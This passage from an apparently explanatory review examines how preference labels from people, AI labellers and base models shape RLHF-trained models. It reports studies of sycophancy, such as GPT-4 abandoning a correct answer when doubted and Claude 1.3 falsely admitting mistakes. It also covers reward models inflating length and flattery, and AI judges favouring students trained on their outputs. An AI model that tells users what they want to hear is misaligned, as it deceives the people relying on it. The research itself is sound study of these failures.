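*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* found similar results for all three types of noise. We would expect such a sharp change near 50% if errors cancel out. Suppose 101 pairs all test whether an accurate answer is better than an inaccurate one, and the reward model learns the majority view. With 30% of labels wrong at random, the majority is almost certain to be right. With 40% wrong, it is right about 98% of the time, with 45% wrong about 84%, and with 50% wrong half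 the time.

This helps explain how labels from ordinary crowd workers can train good policies. But these figures don't apply to an AI labeller whose mistakes are all biased in the same direction.

The training method also affects how much harm label errors do. DPO's penalty for a label keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the chosen answer, so training pushes the model towards certainty even when the label is wrong. Label smoothing counters this by allowing for the chance that each label is wrong. With smoothing of 0.25, the penalty is lowest when the model assigns a 75% probability to the chosen answer being better, which is a score gap of 1.1.

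In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested smoothing on Qwen 3 0.6B, using error-prone labels from a simple classifier. Without smoothing, the policy trained on these labels won 17% of comparisons against one trained on the original human labels, lost 63% and tied the rest. With smoothing of 0.25, it won 25% and lost 40%. Smoothing of 0.4 reduced its losses to 33%, mainly by producing more ties.

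### Sending selected pairs to people

Pooling human and AI labels may not improve on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels for pairs of Reddit summaries and AI labels for new pairs. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suggest that training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers might work better.

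Xu and colleagues instead tried to find the pairs that an AI labeller had got wrong, and sent only those to people. Their method, RLTHF, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair in a random quarter of the dataset.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The researchers sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice.
3. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, GPT-4o's label is probably a mistake that conflicts with its usual choices. The researchers reverse these labels without asking anyone.
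4. People label the pairs with the next-lowest agreement, 4% of the quarter in each round.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels that the previous reward model agreed with. It leaves out many of the doubtful AI labels.
6. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset, and a policy trains on the result.

For example, suppose GPT-4o prefers a summary that leaves out the main point of a post, although it usually prefers complete summaries. The reward model will have learned the usual preference, so it will score the other summary higher. If the gap between the scores is large, the method reverses GPT-4o's label, and if it is small, a person decides.

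People labelled 6% of the full set of conversations, or about 9,700 pairs, and 7% of the summaries, or about 6,500. Xu and colleagues compared the resulting policies with three others. One trained only on GPT-4o's labels, another had the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs, and a third had human labels on every pair. These are their win rates against the starting model:

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
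|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF appears to beat full human labelling at a fraction of the cost, in an experiment that took its "human" labels from public datasets and collected no new ones. Before using them, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels on conversations and 20% of those on summaries.

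RLTHF changed the human labels to match the choices of a reward model trained on the complete set of them, because the datasets contain many mistakes, which are hard to tell apart from the difficult pairs the method looks for. The change also seems to have improved the labels. In the conversation task, it raised the win rate of the policy trained on human labels from 51.0% to 55.7%. But it meant that the experiment tested how few labels it takes to copy that reward model, which is more consistent than real people. RLTHF's reward models eventually matched about 90% of the changed labels, whereas two people comparing summaries or chat answers usually agree 60–80% of the time.

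RLTHF also counted human labels four times and dropped doubtful AI labels, so the comparison with random selection doesn't show that choosing the right pairs made the difference. In a separate test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without those two steps, the same number of targeted human labels raised it to only 75.8%. A fairer test would use both steps with randomly chosen human labels.

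The win rates in the table are again based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments, so human evaluators need to check RLTHF's lead of 2 to 3 points over full human labelling. A developer could do this on a modest scale by collecting new human labels for the pairs the method selects and having other people compare the final policies.

### Extending a few hundred human labels

Galatolo and Beloucif tried a cheaper approach for groups whose preferences differ from those an AI labeller has learned. They took 500 human-labelled pairs of answers from Anthropic's conversations, ran each answer through a language model and recorded the numbers its middle layers produced. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers which answer people had chosen. They used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs and trained a policy on them.

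The probe matched the original human labels on only 57–62% of pairs, but 50,000 of its labels were more useful for DPO than the 500 human labels used directly. For Qwen 3 14B, the policy trained on the probe's labels won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. It also won more often than it lost for three of the other four models, but not for the smallest.

To find out how many human labels the probe's 50,000 were worth, the researchers trained the competing policy on more human labels. With 1,000, it still lost to the probe-trained policy for four of the five models, but with 2,500 it won for all five. This roughly agrees with the price rule for tiers, under which a label that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.04 of an error-free one, so 50,000 are worth about 2,000 error-free labels. The close match may be partly luck, because the rule assumes that mistakes are independent, but all the probe's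 labels derive from the same 500 pairs.

Under DPO, the policy trained on all 50,000 human labels beat the probe-trained policy for every model. The probe seemed to do better with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of pushing towards certainty. For Qwen 3 14B, the IPO policy trained on the probe's labels won 85% of comparisons against the one trained on all the human labels. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels well.

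Their other results cast doubt on this. On two further datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, IPO policies trained on completely random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels for all five models. Random labels contain no information about which answer is better, so IPO may have been damaging the models in these runs. Random labels may have done less damage because they don't train the model in any consistent direction.

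A language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged almost all of these comparisons, which is awkward for a method meant to serve people whose preferences AI judges don't capture. Galatolo and Beloucif acknowledge this and had four people check 250 pairs of answers from the conversation task. With DPO, the four also preferred the policy trained on all the human labels, and with IPO they also preferred the probe-trained policy.

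## Whether trained models take on their labeller's biases

A chat model that flatters its users might have learned to do so from people who preferred flattering answers or from an AI labeller with the same preference. Its base model might also have tended to flatter already. If the chat model labelled its own answers during training, this may have strengthened an existing tendency.

Finding the same bias in a labeller and a model doesn't show that one caused the other, because both could have picked it up elsewhere. To find the cause, researchers need to change one possible source and keep everything else the same:

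| Possible source | Experiment that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Human labellers | Have people with and without the bias label the same pairs, then compare the policies trained on each set |
| AI labeller | Change only the AI labeller, then have people or an unrelated model check the policies for the bias |
| Base model | Train different base models on identical labels |
| The model's own labels | Run several rounds with the model as labeller and several with a fixed outside labeller, checking for the bias after each |

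Researchers have come closest to meeting this standard in studies of the base model. For human labellers, they have mostly inferred the cause from patterns in existing labels.

### Sycophancy from human labels

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is untrue. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta chat models they tested. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then switched to India when the user doubted the answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged.

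All five models had been trained on human feedback. To find out whether crowd workers favoured sycophantic answers, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict the workers' choices from these features.

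Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the workers chose, but the effect was small. All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and workers were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

Even a small lean in the labels can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose people choose the answer that agrees with the user 56% of the time, which is a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.24. At the optimum of reinforcement learning, the odds of an agreeing answer become

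$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where Δr is the score gap and λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 11, so a model that agreed with the user in 10% of its answers would now do so in 55%. If λ is 0.04, the figure is 98%. Training usually stops short of this optimum, and agreeing answers may lose points for other reasons, but a policy can clearly become more biased than the labels it learned from.

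Sharma and colleagues' tests of this step gave mixed results. They had a version of Claude 1.3 write 32 answers to each prompt, then used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best. Choosing from more answers made the model less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer or repeat their mistake about who wrote a poem. But the answers the reward model picked were still more sycophantic than those it picked when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation.

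Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. However, it was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining or fine-tuning on example answers probably contributed too.

The researchers also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably on hard misconceptions.

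This was a demanding test, because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so those who chose a sycophantic answer were probably misled rather than flattered. Experts or fact-checking tools could help with that, but they would help less when the rater is a chat product user who enjoys being agreed with.

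Sharma and colleagues didn't test the cause directly by retraining Claude 2 on labels without the bias towards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence on this question is observational and often can't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the algorithm that optimises it.

A single comparison doesn't record whether an answer won by being better or by being more agreeable, and *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that more preference data therefore can't solve the problem. But a dataset can include pairs that separate the two, such as a polite correction beside a flattering mistake. The crowd workers usually chose correctly between such answers, so their labels contain useful information.

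### Length and other surface features

Length bias is easier to trace than sycophancy, because researchers can measure length in the labels, the reward model's scores and the policy's answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured all three for three datasets, training Llama 7B models on each. Only WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, has labels from people hired to compare answers. Stack uses votes from a technical question-and-answer site. For RLCD, a language model wrote a good answer and a deliberately worse one, so no one had to choose between them.

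| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in reward not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's labellers only slightly favoured longer answers, but the policy's answers more than doubled in length. To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared the rewards within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, answers of the same length received almost no more reward after training than before.

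The researchers then discarded the reward model and rewarded policies only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. On Stack and RLCD, the length-only policies did slightly better than the ordinary ones.

The language models that chose the winners may themselves have favoured length, but this doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, those answers won only 48% of the time, even though they were longer than answers from the model trained for length. Training for length, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, seems to have changed the answers in other ways, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

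Singhal and colleagues also looked at why the reward models relied so heavily on length. The models gave similar scores to the two answers in most training pairs, so they had apparently learned little from those pairs. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher score, including in most of the cases where that ranking was wrong. A few easy pairs in which length predicted the label may therefore have influenced the models disproportionately.

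The most direct test of the labels' effect removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between length and reward. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing also eliminated the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed.

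*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of five surface features, found that reward models can also exaggerate other patterns in their training data. It examined four reward models trained on Skywork, a collection of preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The paper describes these as human choices, but some of Skywork's labels may come from models.

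To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more flattering, vaguer, more technical or more like a list, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People then judged 100 pairs for each feature. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36). The people in this test weren't the original labellers, so some of the gap may reflect different tastes.

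Flattery was an exception, since the reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who switches to AI labels to avoid sycophancy could therefore increase it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested a remedy. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and added the feature to the rejected answer, so that the reward model would learn not to reward it. After further training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). It fell only 3.4 points for length, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery because the correction went too far. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of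 reward models, hardly changed. The researchers didn't train policies against the corrected reward models, so their results can't show how much of the improvement would reach a chat model.

### AI judges and the models they teach

An AI labeller can also pass on its biases. The chat model that Tencent trained on GPT-3.5's labels may be an example, since GPT-3.5 favoured detailed answers and the trained model sometimes added long, inaccurate detail. If a related model then evaluates the trained model, it may give high scores for the same habits, which would hide the problem.

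Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this favouritism. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the students. For two large models, i and j, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right)$$

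Here $w_{ii}$ is the win rate that model i gives its own student, and $\bar w_i$ is that student's average win rate across the two judges. The terms for j are defined the same way. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate against Gemini's, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 38%. Each student's average is 50%, so each judge rates its own student 12 points, or 24%, above that average, and the score is 24%.

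With Mistral 7B as the student, the score depended on how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote these answers, except in the second row of the table, where the writers were Mistral models that had already trained on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
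| The same model | 23.6% |
| The judge had taught that model | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the same family | 2.8% |

The top figure covers only one pair of judges and one student. Across other combinations, the score for the same model ranged from −0.1% to 27.9%. It was close to zero whenever GPT-4o was paired with Llama 3.3, so a model that judges its own student doesn't always favour it.

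The score also can't show which judge is biased. One student's wins are the other's losses, so the score measures how much the two judges disagree about the same contest. Suppose two students are equally good and GPT-4o rates them as equal, but Gemini gives GPT-4o's student a win rate of only 30%. The score would then be 21%, even though only Gemini is biased.

The score does not measure the student's traits, but other tests suggest that the students had picked up their teachers' style. A small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers used another model to remove distinctive style from the students' answers, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting had a similar effect. The judges were poor at recognising their students' answers, so their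 bias towards those answers seems to reflect shared preferences more than recognition.

These students learned from a large model's answers, not its preference labels. The researchers also had GPT-4o and Gemini label pairs of existing answers, then trained students on the labels with DPO. The score was only 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47% in the symmetrical example. A lower score makes sense because an answer gives a student hundreds of words to imitate, while a label only shows which of two answers won.

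*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge model's preference for something unrelated to the compared text could pass to a student model through labels alone. The judge and student were the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the effect varied between preferences. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that unrelated preferences could also pass through a judge's scores, but the shifts were small and appeared in 17 of 48 settings. The students had under 2 billion parameters, and the shifts were not detectable when the judge came from another model family. Neither study shows how often this happens by accident when companies train large models.

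Choosing a less closely related judge is the simplest way to reduce favouritism, and the lower scores across model series suggest it works. Li and colleagues also tried correcting a related judge, GPT-4, using comparisons that people had already labelled. They counted how often it wrongly favoured its students and subtracted how often it wrongly favoured their opponents. This difference was 17.8 points before correction. Measuring the judge's bias on separate examples and adjusting its scores reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Having the judge reason first reduced it to 15.6, while changing its instructions or paraphrasing the answers didn't help.

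These remedies make evaluation fairer but don't change the student. A developer has to measure a trait, such as overusing bullet points, before and after training to know whether the student has taken it on.

### Biases from the base model

Changing the labeller can't remove a bias the model had before training on labels began. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found such biases by comparing reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The comparison focused on two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

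Their method ranks possible one-word answers:

1. Give the reward model a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Try each word as the answer and record its score.
3. Rank the words by score.
4. Find the middle rank of the agency words and of the communion words, and compare these between reward models.

The researchers did this for ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing. For the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the models weren't simply favouring familiar words.

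The difference between the two families was 0.40–0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. If the ranks in both families followed a bell curve, a random rank from the family that favoured a group of words would be better than one from the other family about 61% of the time. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

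The ten reward models came from several developers and differed in their training, but one developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

The same pattern appeared in the language models themselves. Before chat training, Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words as more probable than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma favoured communion words. The researchers also compared 21 pairs of chat models of various sizes, with one Llama and one Gemma in each pair. In every pair, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

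To test whether preference training would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma chat models, using identical labels and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the difference was largest at the start, shrank until about a third of the way through training, and never disappeared.

The researchers then used 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data narrowed the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion words more strongly than Gemma did, and the gap between Qwen and Llama remained after 106,000 comparisons.

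A pair of Llama and Gemma reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities and may also have preserved its biases, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary reward models.

This experiment isolates the effect of the starting model, because the labels were identical. It doesn't show which base model is better, since neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. But a developer choosing a base model could unknowingly choose the reward model's values too. Replacing crowd workers with experts or an AI labeller would change the labels, but the reward model would still start with the same leanings.

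Christian and colleagues measured scores for one-word answers and didn't train chat policies against these reward models, so the effect on full conversations is uncertain. They cite related work that found similar patterns in longer answers, and work by Murthy and colleagues in which differences between base models narrowed during RLHF but didn't disappear. A policy also starts from its own base model, and the penalty for drifting from that model helps preserve any biases the model has.

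Developers can test several base models with the same labels before choosing one, or collect more labels on questions where the base models differ. More comparisons narrowed the gap in this experiment, but Christian and colleagues didn't test targeted labels or changes to the pretraining data.

### Models that label their own answers

A model can also act as its own labeller. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them and trains on the resulting preferences with DPO. The improved model then repeats the process. The researchers reported that the model got better at both following instructions and judging answers over successive rounds, but they expected the gains to level off eventually.

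A slight preference can build up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose half of a model's answers use bullet points and, when only one answer in a pair has them, the model chooses that answer 60% of the time. If the next version imitates the chosen answers, 55% of its answers will have bullet points. If this repeats with the same preference, the share reaches about 60% after two rounds, 65% after three and 89% after ten.

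A fixed outside labeller with the same preference would cause the same rise. Self-labelling adds a further risk because training changes the labeller as well as the policy. If the model's preference for bullet points grows as it uses them more, perhaps from 60% to 70% or 80%, the share would rise faster. The preference could also weaken if training makes the model a better judge. To tell which effect is stronger, researchers would need to compare self-labelling with a fixed labeller over the same number of rounds.

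There is some evidence that self-bias grows when models revise their own work. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), models gave themselves feedback on translations and mathematical solutions, then used it to write new versions. Over ten rounds, their ratings of their own answers moved further from an independent measure of quality. GPT-4 and Gemini, for example, overestimated how much their translations had improved. But the experiment didn't change the models' weights, so it can't show what happens when a model trains on its own labels.

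*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated self-training strengthens a model's existing biases, assuming the model learns from examples in its prompt roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would. The proof covers models that learn from their own text, without choosing between answers. In the paper's experiments, some features of language didn't change steadily in one direction when models were fine-tuned on their own text, so bias may not keep growing for every trait.

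*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), another theoretical paper, is more encouraging. It offers guarantees for a version of self-rewarding training in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. This training makes likely answers more likely. For example, it could square the probabilities of two answers and rescale them to sum to 100%, which would turn 60% and 40% into 69% and 31%. This helps when the likelier answer is better, but it would strengthen a bias if the biased answer was likelier. This reward also differs from asking a model to judge answers, because a model may rate an answer highly without being likely to write it.

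Lee and colleagues tested direct RLAIF with one model as both labeller and starting model, and their result gives some practical evidence for self-labelling. People judged the trained policy's replies to be better, which is more convincing than a model's own report of progress. But the labeller stayed fixed during training, so its judgements couldn't drift along with the policy.

An outside check can also supply information that the model lacks, as the answer key did for GPT-3.5 in Tencent's experiment. An answer key could also help a model that labels its own outputs on questions with known answers, though Tencent tested this with a separate labeller. On questions of taste, a developer could have people or an unrelated model judge a fresh sample after each round, and stop if the model's own scores keep rising while the outside scores don't.
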